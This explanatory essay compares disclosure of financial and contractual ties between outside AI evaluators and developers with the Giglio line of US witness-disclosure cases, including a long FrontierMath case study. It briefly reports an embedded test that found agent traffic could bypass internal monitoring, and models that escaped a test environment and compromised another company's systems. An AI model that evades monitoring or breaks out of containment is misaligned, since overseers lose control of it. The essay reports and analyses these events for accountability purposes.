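# Disclosing the financial and contractual ties of outside AI evaluators: what the Giglio rule on witness deals can and cannot supply

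## Who evaluates AI systems from outside, and what ties can they have to the developer?

An outside evaluation of an AI system is a test or review by people who do not work for the developer, the company that built the system. These evaluators, who may be individuals or organisations, try to find out what a model can do (for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network), whether its safeguards hold, and whether the developer manages the risks as well as it claims. Developers cite the findings as evidence that their systems are safe.

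Many evaluators depend on the developers they assess for money, access to the models or permission to publish. Witnesses in criminal trials can have similar ties to the prosecution. In *Giglio v. United States* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose the promises they have made to a key witness, and that a careless omission breaches this duty just as a deliberate one does. Could that rule be a model for requiring AI developers or regulators to disclose an evaluator's payments, equity and side arrangements, and if so, how much of it would carry over from a criminal trial to a commercial test report?

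### Evaluations and audits

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI developers, described three jobs that outsiders do. They may confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests or checking that its conclusions follow from the results. They may test the same safety claim with their own methods, including trying to get around the safeguards as an attacker would. Or they may supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks during a busy period of testing. An evaluator who does only the last job is close to an ordinary contractor, so a reader learns little from the word "external" alone.

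The Forum left audits and regulatory compliance out of its account. An auditor checks whether a company complies with criteria fixed in advance, such as a statute, a technical standard or the company's own published safety rules. An Illinois law will require large developers to commission such an audit every year from 2028. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, pointed out in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that anything called an audit needs criteria for both the audit and the auditor. One respondent to its consultation wanted AI audits to be as close as possible to a yes-or-no question, at least where auditors could be liable for false assurance.

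Most evaluation of the most advanced ("frontier") models does not produce a yes-or-no answer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, recently reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In such work, the evaluator decides what to examine, how hard to probe and how to word the conclusion. A tie to the developer could influence any of those decisions without anyone writing anything false. An auditor with a fixed checklist has less room for such influence, but still has some.

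### How outside evaluations come about

The simplest arrangement is voluntary testing before release. METR's staff wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that they had piloted informal procedures of this kind with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, which gave them some non-public access and free computing credits. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that evaluators usually test a version of the model by sending it prompts through an external interface and reading the answers, and see little of the company's internal systems. Voluntary work can be broader. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their own companies, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

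A developer can also pay an evaluator for its work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture would test its models and their safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this. Anthropic acknowledged there that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company considers pooled or government funding preferable to its own.

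Accenture's staff are to work inside the company, so theirs is an embedded assessment, in which the developer gives outsiders employee-like access to its internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its own offices. Charnock and colleagues date the first case to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The work exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one where changing a single setting let an agent's traffic bypass the monitoring entirely. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI after that company's models had escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved. By October, six METR employees had equipment and workspace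 at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Other industries have long had on-site inspection. US law forbids the slaughter of animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. Unlike those inspectors, who have legal authority to be on site, an embedded AI evaluator is there because the developer agreed to it.

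Governments run their own taxpayer-funded evaluators, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. A government body has an advantage when a test involves classified subjects, such as weapons design, because the developer may lack the data and expertise. Public money also reaches private evaluators such as METR, which lists the AI Security Institute among its funders and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European Union's AI Office.

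The newest arrangement is the independent verification organization (IVO), an evaluator that a government has designated or licensed to assess AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an IVO as an expert-led body that impartially checks whether a system meets specific criteria for safety, risk and trustworthiness. In September 2026, California enacted a scheme for designating IVOs, but it does not require developers to use one.

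### Who chooses, who pays and who reads

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who controls access | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing before release | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | Often the evaluator's donors; the developer may add free use of its models | Developer | Developer; the public if the terms allow |
| Commissioned work | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer; the public if the contract allows |
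| Embedded assessment | Developer | Donors (METR) or the developer (Accenture) | Developer, on agreed terms | Developer; the public, after any redactions |
| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Developer, unless a statute compels it | Government and developer; the public in part |
| State-designated IVO | Developer, from those the state has approved; a neutral fund in some proposals | Developer, directly or through a pooled fund | Developer, unless a statute compels it | Developer and, in some proposals, an oversight body, regulators and courts; the public in summary |

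Developers hold most of these means of influence. Kalkar and colleagues observe that whether a developer invites or hires an evaluator makes little difference here, because the developer sets the terms either way.

Most people who rely on an evaluation took no part in it. A hospital or bank may use it to decide whether to buy the system, an insurer to decide what to charge for covering it, and a regulator to decide whether to step in. Courts may come to use evaluations too. Under a pilot scheme in Connecticut, a company whose system passes an IVO's assessment can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Few of these readers could repeat the test, and they may never see all the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full findings to the company and an oversight body, and to a regulator or court where something needs correcting. The public would get a formal statement of the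 scope, the overall result and the limitations. This seems a sensible way to protect trade secrets, but anyone who doesn't receive the full findings must take most of the work on trust, and so has good reason to ask what the evaluator stood to gain or lose.

### Three kinds of tie

A tie is any payment, equity, benefit, employment link or contract term that connects an evaluator to the developer it assesses.

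Payment is the most obvious tie. Anthropic, for example, pays Accenture to evaluate it. Kalkar and colleagues compare this sort of arrangement to the credit ratings market before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could switch to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Even without a bribe, an evaluator who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

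Equity covers shares, stock options and other forms of ownership. Suppose a researcher leaves a developer, keeps some of its shares, and a year later tests the developer's new model for an outside evaluator. A damaging report could delay the release and reduce the value of the researcher's shares. Neither the contract between the two organisations nor the evaluator's accounts would show this tie, because the researcher holds the shares personally.

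Side arrangements are terms outside the fee that could affect findings, such as a confidentiality clause, a right to review drafts, free computing credits or a promise of future work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed at the start of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their review for METR and to redact any part of it. They added that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that METR had changed none of its conclusions. This is good evidence about that review, but not about how often developers use such vetoes, because readers never see a vetoed review. About two weeks later, METR published another review of the same risk report on better terms. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR was free to disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended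 significantly on the missing material.

Influences other than financial and contractual ties can also bias an evaluator's judgement. Kalkar and colleagues mention political and ideological commitments, which they consider harder to identify and contain than financial conflicts. A duty to list payments, shares and contract terms would not cover these commitments.

### Why access is a benefit

Evaluators need access to a model to do their work, but that access is also worth a good deal to them. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but by its own account it uses "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small units of text that models process, and developers normally charge for them. METR uses the free tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

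Early or deep access matters more than the saving. An evaluator who has it can publish findings that nobody else can produce, when people want them, which helps attract donors and staff. The developer can ration this access. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers who withheld details of their models or demanded results on very short deadlines. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on the developer for future work may soften their findings, and that a developer who decides case by case when to invite outsiders may do so mainly when it expects favorable results.

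In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic could not revoke, and concludes, partly for that reason, that METR cannot be a meaningful check. The premise is true of any evaluator without a legal right of access. The conclusion seems too strong, since METR published its doubts about the early-warning threshold while its access still depended on Anthropic's permission. But one published disagreement doesn't show how an evaluator would act if a much harsher finding put the relationship at risk. An evaluator that truthfully reports taking no money from developers may therefore still have a tie to them, because it may depend on them for access.

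### Forbidding, managing and disclosing

Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A ban on financial dependence is weaker than a ban on payment, because a large consultancy with many other clients can arguably take a fee without becoming dependent. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid making payment contingent on the result, whether it rewards a favourable finding or the discovery of more failures.

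Managing a tie means keeping it but limiting its influence. An evaluator can remove a staff member who owns shares in the developer from the project, rotate staff between assessments, or make them wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed. Kalkar and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach, a pooled fund. Developers would still pay, but an administrator independent of them would choose the evaluator and pay it from the fund.

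Disclosure tells the reader about a tie but does not remove it. The three remedies are easy to combine. METR, for example, undertakes to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose in its reports any that remain. Some ties are hard to avoid, because nobody can evaluate a model without access to it. People with the right expertise are also scarce, and Charnock and colleagues think it would be impractical to exclude everyone with past connections to a developer. They therefore expect proportionate disclosure and management to be particularly important.

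Disclosure conflicts with confidentiality practices that evaluators have good reason to keep. METR (2026) sorts information about non-public access, funding and its relationships with developers into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on. This protects the developer during the test, but secrecy about terms and payments is much harder to justify once the developer has begun to cite the result in public.

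## What must prosecutors disclose about their witnesses, and why is carelessness no excuse?

Prosecutors also keep much of their work confidential, but once they put a witness in front of a jury, the US Constitution forbids them to hide what they have offered that witness in return for testifying. The leading decision arose from a small bank fraud. It could be useful outside the criminal courts largely because it isn't clear that any of the prosecutors involved set out to deceive the jury.

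### Three prosecutors and one promise

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Giglio v. United States* (1972), officials at the Manufacturers Hanover Trust Company discovered in June 1966 that one of their tellers, Robert Taliento, had cashed several forged money orders. Taliento confessed to FBI agents that he had given John Giglio a customer's signature card. He said Giglio used the card to forge $2,300 in money orders, which Taliento then passed through the bank's normal channels. He repeated this to a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring serious federal charges. The grand jury charged Giglio. The government named Taliento as a co-conspirator but did not charge him.

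At the trial two years later, Taliento was the only witness who linked Giglio to the crime. Giglio's lawyer pressed him on whether anyone had offered him leniency for implicating somebody else. Taliento answered that nobody had told him he wouldn't be prosecuted, and that he believed he still could be. The prosecutor told the jury in closing that Taliento had "received no promises that he would not be indicted". The jury convicted Giglio, and the court sentenced him to five years in prison.

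The prosecutor's assurance was wrong. While Giglio's appeal was pending, his lawyer found evidence of a promise, and the government then filed sworn statements from three lawyers in the same office. DiPaola, who had presented the case to the grand jury, said he had agreed that Taliento would not be prosecuted if he testified there and at Giglio's trial. Golden, who took over the case for trial, said DiPaola had told him that Taliento had no immunity and had been spared because he was very young and Giglio had taken advantage of him. Hoey, the head of the office, had met Taliento and his lawyer shortly before the trial and warned them that Taliento would definitely be prosecuted if he refused to testify, and that if he testified he would have to rely on the government's "good judgment and conscience".

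All three may have been telling the truth. DiPaola could have made an informal promise and later told Golden that he had granted no immunity, which would have been correct in a narrow sense. Golden would then have misled the jury while believing what he said. The trial court did not try to find out what had happened. It reasoned that DiPaola had no authority to make such a promise, and that the jury would have convicted Giglio anyway.

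The Supreme Court didn't try to find out either, but it reached the opposite result. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote the opinion, considered it enough that the first government lawyer to deal with Taliento now said he had made the promise. All seven justices who took part agreed that Giglio should have a new trial.

### Why a deal counts as evidence

DiPaola's promise mattered because it was a reason for the jury to doubt Taliento, even though it had no direct bearing on whether Giglio forged anything. Lawyers call this kind of evidence impeachment evidence. The Court had already decided in *Napue v. Illinois* (1959) that it can be as important as evidence about the crime itself.

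The main witness against Henry Napue was George Hamer, who was serving 199 years for the same murder, the killing of a policeman during a robbery at a Chicago cocktail lounge. The lounge had been dimly lit and some witnesses had left the state, so the case depended largely on Hamer's testimony. The prosecutor had promised to recommend a shorter sentence for him. In front of the jury, the prosecutor asked Hamer whether he had made any such promise. Hamer said no, and the prosecutor let the answer stand. The promise came to light only because the prosecutor, after leaving the office, tried to keep it by asking a court to reduce Hamer's sentence, and described it in his petition.

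The Court held that a state may not knowingly use false testimony to convict someone, even when the falsehood concerns only the witness's credibility. A jury's verdict may depend on whether jurors believe a witness, and to judge that they need to know what the witness stands to gain.

Illinois replied that the jurors already knew Hamer might have a motive to please somebody, because he had told them that a public defender had offered to do what he could for him. The Court rejected this argument. A jury that knew about the real promise might have concluded that Hamer had invented testimony to win the favour of the official who was prosecuting the case and could help him. So giving the audience some general reason for suspicion isn't enough. Admitting a minor interest can even make things worse if it leads people to think they have heard about everything.

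### Why good faith is no defence

Napue's prosecutor knew Hamer was lying. Four years later, in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Court considered evidence that the prosecution had failed to hand over. John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in murder but said his companion, Boblit, had done the killing. Before the trial, Brady's lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements to the police. The prosecution showed him several but withheld one in which Boblit admitted the killing.

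The Court held that withholding favourable evidence after such a request violates due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, "irrespective of the good faith or bad faith of the prosecution". The justices explained that the rule was meant to spare the accused an unfair trial, not to punish society for a prosecutor's misdeeds. The prosecutor's motive therefore does not matter, because a defendant who goes to trial without important evidence is equally badly off whether the prosecutor hid it or mislaid it.

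Justice Byron White agreed with the outcome but would have left any broad disclosure rule to legislators and the bodies that write court procedure. His objection has some force for anyone who wants to borrow the rule, because the justices announced a principle and left most of the practical detail for later cases.

In *Giglio*, Burger combined *Napue*'s point about credibility with *Brady*'s rule that a prosecutor's good faith is irrelevant. Golden's ignorance of the promise did not help the government. Burger wrote that the prosecutor's office is "an entity" that speaks for the government, so a promise by one of its lawyers counts as the government's promise. It made no difference that DiPaola lacked authority to make the promise or that he had failed to tell his colleagues about it.

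In support, Burger cited the Restatement (Second) of Agency, a standard summary of the law on when people and organisations are responsible for what others do on their behalf. This is mostly private law that applies to ordinary businesses, so attribution is the part of *Giglio* that depends least on the special position of prosecutors.

Burger added that the omission was the prosecutor's responsibility "whether the nondisclosure was a result of negligence or design". He wrote that large offices could set up procedures to make sure that every lawyer on a case receives all the relevant information. He was answering the obvious objection that nobody in a big office can know what every colleague has said to every witness, and the procedures serve to show that the burden is bearable. He did not describe them or say that an office with good procedures would be excused if they failed.

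In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Court made prosecutors responsible for disclosing evidence known outside their own office. A Louisiana jury had sentenced Curtis Kyles to death for shooting a woman outside a New Orleans supermarket. An informant known as Beanie had led the police to him. Beanie had been driving the victim's car, was a suspect in another murder, and told the police that he wasn't "doing all of this for nothing". They repeatedly assured him that he would not lose the $400 he said he had paid for the car. The defence never received any of his statements to the police or the first statements of several eyewitnesses, some of which differed sharply from their trial testimony.

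Louisiana pointed out that the police had not told the prosecutor about some of this material until after the trial. The Court ordered a new trial by five votes to four. Justice David Souter wrote that a prosecutor has a duty to learn of any evidence favourable to the defence that is known to others acting for the government in the case, including the police. He quoted Burger's remark about procedures and argued that if prosecutors could be excused for not knowing what the police knew, the police would in effect decide what the defence was allowed to see. The same argument applies to any organisation that can divide its knowledge between departments. If what one department knew did not count as known to the whole organisation, the safest policy would be to keep the people who speak in public away from the people who make the deals.

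The *Giglio* duty applies regardless of fault, but only if somebody on the government's side knew about the evidence. If Taliento had privately hoped for mercy, and no official had said anything to encourage him, there would have been no promise to disclose.

### Payment that depends on satisfaction

*United States v. Bagley* (1985) is the decision closest to a commercial arrangement, because its witnesses had contracts. In the spring of 1977, two railroad security guards, James O'Connor and Donald Mitchell, helped the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) investigate an acquaintance, Hughes Bagley. Before trial, Bagley's lawyer asked the government to disclose "any deals, promises or inducements" it had made to its witnesses. The government disclosed none and handed over sworn statements in which both men declared that nobody had promised them a reward.

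Bagley chose to be tried by a judge instead of a jury. The judge acquitted him of the firearms charges but convicted him of drug offences involving Valium pills, for which O'Connor had given him $8 in all. In 1980, Bagley requested the government's records under the Freedom of Information Act and received two forms that O'Connor and Mitchell had signed seven months before the trial. Each was headed "Contract for Purchase of Information and Payment of Lump Sum Therefor". In them, ATF promised to pay what the information was worth once a regional director was satisfied that it had achieved its purpose. One day after signing the contracts, the men signed the last of their statements denying any reward. ATF paid them $300 each shortly after the conviction.

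The prosecutor testified that he had not known about the contracts and would have handed them over if he had. No Supreme Court justice treated this as an excuse for failing to disclose them.

The government also argued that the forms contained no promise, since the amount was blank when the men signed and the agency was free to pay nothing. Justice Harry Blackmun accepted that this was technically correct but thought it made matters worse. Unlike a witness whose fee is guaranteed, one who will be paid only if the government is pleased with the result has a direct personal stake in a conviction. Blackmun concluded that the uncertainty "served only to strengthen any incentive to testify falsely". Only one other justice joined this part of his opinion, so it isn't binding, but the reasoning is persuasive. It suggests that a disclosure rule limited to enforceable promises would miss some of the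 strongest incentives. Burger had already used wider wording in *Giglio*, where he said the jury was entitled to know of "any understanding or agreement" about a future prosecution.

The Supreme Court ruled against Bagley. An appeals court had overturned his conviction, holding that the government's failure to disclose the contracts made reversal automatic. The justices disagreed and sent the case back with instructions to consider whether disclosing the contracts could have changed the result.

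The trial judge had already said that the contracts would not have changed his mind. In *Bagley v. Lumpkin* (1986), the Ninth Circuit held that his own reaction did not settle the matter, because the test is objective and depends on how the missing evidence might have affected the outcome. The judge had also treated the contracts only as a sign of possible bias, but they also showed that the witnesses, O'Connor and Mitchell, had lied under oath. The two had given the only testimony on the drug charges, and the court overturned the conviction.

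### How much must the omission matter?

Under *Giglio*, a defendant is entitled to a new trial only if the undisclosed evidence was material, meaning that it mattered enough to the outcome. It is not enough that the prosecution's files contained something that might have been useful. The test is much easier for the defendant to meet when the prosecution knowingly let false testimony stand than when the government withheld evidence.

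Since *Bagley*, the test for withheld evidence has been whether there is a "reasonable probability" that disclosure would have changed the result. A court asks whether the omission undermines its confidence in the verdict. Souter explained in *Kyles* that a different result need not be more likely than not. The court must consider all the withheld evidence together, so several omissions may justify a new trial even if none would alone.

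For false testimony, the test is whether there is "any reasonable likelihood" that the falsehood could have affected the jury. The two tests differ greatly despite their similar wording. In *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025), the Court explained that the false-testimony test in effect requires the government to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict.

| | Withheld evidence | False testimony |
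|---|---|---|
| What the defendant must show first | The government's side had favourable evidence and did not disclose it | A witness said something untrue, and the prosecution knew and did not correct it |
| Does good faith help the prosecution? | No | Not once it knows that the testimony is false |
| How much must the error matter? | A reasonable probability of a different result | Any reasonable likelihood of an effect on the verdict |
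| Who bears the risk of doubt? | Mostly the defendant | The government |

Suppose a bookkeeper testifies against her employer in a fraud trial, company records support most of her story, and the prosecution forgot to disclose a promise of leniency. If nobody asked her about a deal, a court might uphold the conviction because the records make a different result too unlikely. Now suppose the defence did ask, she denied having a deal, and a prosecutor who knew this was false said nothing. Even with the same records, the government would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that her false answer did not contribute to the conviction. The law is stricter in the second case because the jury was given false testimony about something it needed to know.

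In *Giglio*, the government both withheld the promise and denied it in front of the jury, so the case fits both the test for withheld evidence and the test for false testimony. Burger used the false-testimony test, although Golden said he did not know that his denial was untrue. The best explanation seems to be that Burger attributed DiPaola's knowledge of the promise to the government. If that is right, an organisation can face the stricter test for a false statement its spokesman believed, if a colleague knew the truth.

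*Glossip* shows how difficult it can be to prove what one person knew. Justin Sneed beat a motel owner to death in Oklahoma in 1997. He avoided a death sentence by testifying that the manager, Richard Glossip, had put him up to it, and his word was the only direct evidence for that claim. At a second trial in 2004, Sneed said that he had been given lithium after asking for cold medicine and that he had never seen a psychiatrist. In fact, a jail psychiatrist named Trombka had prescribed it for bipolar disorder. Nearly two decades later, the state released eight boxes of documents, which included a prosecutor's notes of an interview with Sneed containing the words "on Lithium?" and "Dr Trumpet?".

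Five justices concluded from this and other evidence that the prosecutor had known Sneed's testimony was false, as Oklahoma's attorney general had conceded, and they ordered a new trial. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with them about the law but thought the notes had several plausible explanations, and would have sent the case back to the state court. Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito would have denied relief. More than twenty years after the trial, the justices could not agree on what a few scribbled words showed about one lawyer's state of mind. A rule that depends only on whether the government's side had the evidence and disclosed it avoids most of this dispute.

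The materiality requirement has a serious weakness. Courts apply it after the trial, with the whole record before them, but prosecutors have to apply it beforehand, to evidence nobody else has seen. The prosecutors who most want to win are also the most likely to persuade themselves that an awkward document won't matter. Louisiana complained in *Kyles* that prosecutors could not tell in advance what would later prove important, and asked for more leeway. Souter replied that a prosecutor who is unsure should disclose. This is sensible advice, but how far prosecutors follow it depends on how much they fear a later reversal.

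The materiality requirement can also leave a clear failure without any remedy. In *Strickler v. Greene* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court listed three parts of a *Brady* violation: the evidence must favour the accused, the state must have suppressed it "either willfully or inadvertently", and the accused must have suffered prejudice as a result. The Court found that the record unquestionably established the first two. But it was not convinced that the missing evidence would have changed the result, so it held that Virginia had not violated the rule. Under this test, an immaterial omission does not breach the constitutional duty at all.

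### Who has to ask, and when

*Brady* concerned evidence that the defence had requested, but the Court later dropped the requirement of a request. As Adu Poku (2023) explains in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, defence lawyers often don't know that favourable evidence exists, so they can't ask for it. The prosecution has the evidence and therefore must disclose it without being asked.

In *Banks v. Dretke* (2004), Texas prosecutors had concealed that an important witness was a paid police informant. The state argued that Banks should have uncovered this sooner. The Court said prosecutors may not hide evidence and leave defendants to find it. The majority in *Glossip* took the same approach to false testimony. Oklahoma's court had reasoned that the defence knew, or should have known, that Sneed was taking lithium. The justices answered that the state must correct a false statement regardless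 of what the defence knew or could have found out.

A request can still make a difference. Blackmun noted in *Bagley* that a lawyer who asks a specific question and gets an incomplete answer will naturally assume there is nothing more to find, and may give up a promising line of inquiry. A court can consider this when judging how the trial might have gone. The statements denying any reward are a likely reason Bagley's lawyer did not cross-examine O'Connor and Mitchell about rewards.

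The duty applies at trial. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose impeachment information about their witnesses before a defendant agrees to plead guilty. This follows fairly naturally from the rule's purpose, which is to make trials fair. But most criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so many defendants make their most important decision without this protection. A defendant in Giglio's position who was offered a plea bargain would have to judge the strength of the case with no constitutional right to know about the promise to Taliento.

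### A remedy that undoes the result

When the government withholds evidence, this doctrine applies regardless of fault, so it is broader than a rule against negligence. A court in a negligence case asks whether someone took reasonable care, and Golden might have passed that test. By his account, he had spoken to the lawyer who handled the case before him and relied on the answer. Under *Giglio* his care was irrelevant, because the jury had still heard something false about the only witness who mattered.

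The rule also stops short of punishing prosecutors. Giglio won a new trial, and the government was free to call Taliento again as long as the jury heard about the promise. The Court did not fine or discipline any of the three lawyers. DiPaola was still working in the office when he signed his sworn statement in 1969, and he stayed until shortly before the Supreme Court heard the case.

These two features depend on each other. Punishing Golden for repeating what a colleague had told him would be harsh, but it is much easier to justify taking away a verdict that the government might not have won if the jury had known the truth. Similarly, a shop that overcharges a customer by mistake has to return the money, whether or not anyone can prove dishonesty. If the remedy were a fine or the loss of a licence, the argument for ignoring fault would be much weaker.

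Courts can also fit the remedy to the harm. In Brady's case, the Maryland court decided that Boblit's confession could not have reduced the crime below first-degree murder but might have affected Brady's sentence. It therefore ordered a new hearing on punishment alone, and the Supreme Court approved.

Overturning a verdict can still mean a retrial after memories have faded and witnesses have died, and victims' families have to go through the case again. The Court's order in *Glossip* came 28 years after the killing. This is why the materiality test is so important. Blackmun warned in *Bagley* that if every omission counted as an error, however trivial, prosecutors would face an impossible burden and no verdict would be secure. A negligence rule limits liability by requiring fault. The *Giglio* duty does not require fault for withheld evidence, so the materiality test has to limit it instead.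 A rule that copied the no-fault part without the materiality test would be much more demanding than the one the Court adopted.

Professional standards for American lawyers call for prosecutors to disclose more evidence than the Constitution requires, but the duty depends on what the individual prosecutor knew or intended. Souter observed in *Kyles* that the American Bar Association's standards call for disclosure of any evidence that tends to clear the accused or reduce the punishment, even if it would probably not have changed the result. But the standard he quoted tells a prosecutor not to "intentionally" withhold such evidence, and the association's model rule of conduct covers evidence known to the prosecutor. The constitutional duty applies to the whole team, whatever anyone intended. This difference is reasonable because the professional standards govern how a lawyer should behave,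 while the constitutional rule determines whether a verdict can stand.

Neither does much to uncover a hidden deal. A court can order a new trial only after somebody has found the evidence, and in these cases finding it often depended on luck or on some other law. Napue learned of Hamer's bargain because the prosecutor tried to honour it. Glossip's lawyers had to wait until the state opened its files. Bagley found the contracts more than two years after his conviction, by using a statutory right to request a federal agency's records.

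## Which ties between evaluators and developers are known, and how did they come to light?

Some ties between AI evaluators and developers have also come to light by chance. The best-documented one became fully public because a contractor complained on an internet forum, and the latest dispute came to light because people close to private negotiations talked to a news agency. Outsiders know about most of the other ties only because the evaluator or the developer chose to announce them.

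The parties have confirmed nearly every tie described here. Critics suspect that some of these ties affected the evaluators' work, but the published evidence does not show that any of them changed a result. Outsiders would often have had no way to notice if one had.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch kept the problems unpublished because a model trained on a problem may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2 percent. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25 percent.

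At the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI. The following month a contractor on the project published a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complaining that many people who worked on the problems had not known about the connection. The contractor had also heard second-hand that OpenAI could see the problems and their answers.

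Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied on the forum and confirmed both points. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained more fully that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems that formed the core of the benchmark. Epoch could test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI, whose model had the record score, therefore had problems and answers that its competitors could not see without its permission.

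The mathematicians were the people most directly misled. More than 60 had contributed, according to a commenter on the post. To keep the questions from leaking, Epoch had asked contractors to sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email about the problems or put them into common online tools. Many of the mathematicians believed that nobody outside Epoch would see the answers. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch had told some of them that an AI lab was paying, but had not done so systematically or named the lab.

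Epoch's two explanations differ in several places.

| | Besiroglu's reply on the forum | Epoch's later account |
|---|---|---|
| What could Epoch tell contributors? | The contract prevented it from disclosing the source of the money | It could have told them that an AI company was paying |
| What could OpenAI see? | A large fraction of the problems and solutions | Every problem, and the solutions to all but 50 |
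| Was there a reserved set for independent testing? | Yes, and OpenAI had not seen it | Epoch was still finalising it, and OpenAI would see the problems but not the solutions |
| Who owned the problems? | Not mentioned | OpenAI |
| Could OpenAI train its models on them? | No, under a verbal agreement | Not mentioned |

The two answers about contributors can both be true. A contract that stopped Epoch from naming OpenAI could still have let it say that an AI company was paying, and Epoch did tell a few contributors that much. If so, Epoch's failure to tell the others was its own choice or oversight, not something OpenAI required.

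The answers about the reserved problems are harder to reconcile. Besiroglu wrote as though the problems already existed. At about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician wrote on Reddit that the organisation was still developing them and had not yet verified o3's score. Besiroglu may have written loosely without meaning to deceive anyone. But the reply was meant to clear up a misunderstanding, and anyone who relied on it would have thought the score easier to check than it was. As with the prosecutor's mistaken assurance in *Giglio*, good faith would not have made the statement less misleading.

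Epoch says the delay occurred because it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November launch but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. Epoch did not give OpenAI's reason for waiting in either of its statements. In effect, OpenAI decided when the public would learn that it had paid for the test, and the disclosure came when it had a good score to report. In the meantime, the technology site Ars Technica told its readers that the problems remained unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

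Readers learned very little even from the December acknowledgement. One forum user pointed out that "support" could mean many things besides money. The acknowledgement also left out that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the solutions, and Epoch has admitted that it explained neither then. Readers could think they knew about the relationship when they knew only part of it, like the jurors in *Napue*, who knew about a small favour to the witness but not the large one.

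Some people on the forum suspected that OpenAI would train its models on the problems. Besiroglu answered that the verbal agreement ruled this out. A commenter urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing. A contributing mathematician doubted that a written agreement would be very reassuring, because it wasn't clear how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept to it.

OpenAI could also have benefited without breaking the agreement. A developer can try many small changes to a model, score each version on the problems, and keep the changes that raise the score. The developer has then used the test to decide how to build the model, even if the model never trains on the problems. Doing this at scale requires having the problems and answers in-house, and OpenAI was the only developer that did.

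The tie and the secrecy are proven, but any influence on o3's score is only suspected, and none of this shows that the score was wrong. Epoch's lead mathematician personally believed it was genuine and thought OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had finished its own test.

One commenter, who had at first thought the matter minor, came to see OpenAI's access as a serious problem but still considered the undisclosed funding a small one. This seems right, because OpenAI's score would have been much easier to trust if the company had paid for the problems but never received the answers. Several of the angriest commenters also objected to the access, because they thought the mathematicians had unknowingly helped a developer build more powerful models. A rule that only required Epoch to name its funders would not have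 revealed OpenAI's access, which was the most important term of the contract.

The amount of money is still unclear. Epoch's account gives no figure, and a commenter estimated from job adverts and rates of pay that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million to produce.

Epoch apologised and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both to the public without being asked. It did not end the relationship with OpenAI, which had already commissioned a further set of harder problems. When a forum user asked whether Epoch would give its next benchmark to AI developers, an Epoch employee expected it to stay private but declined to commit Epoch to that publicly.

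### METR's money and its donors

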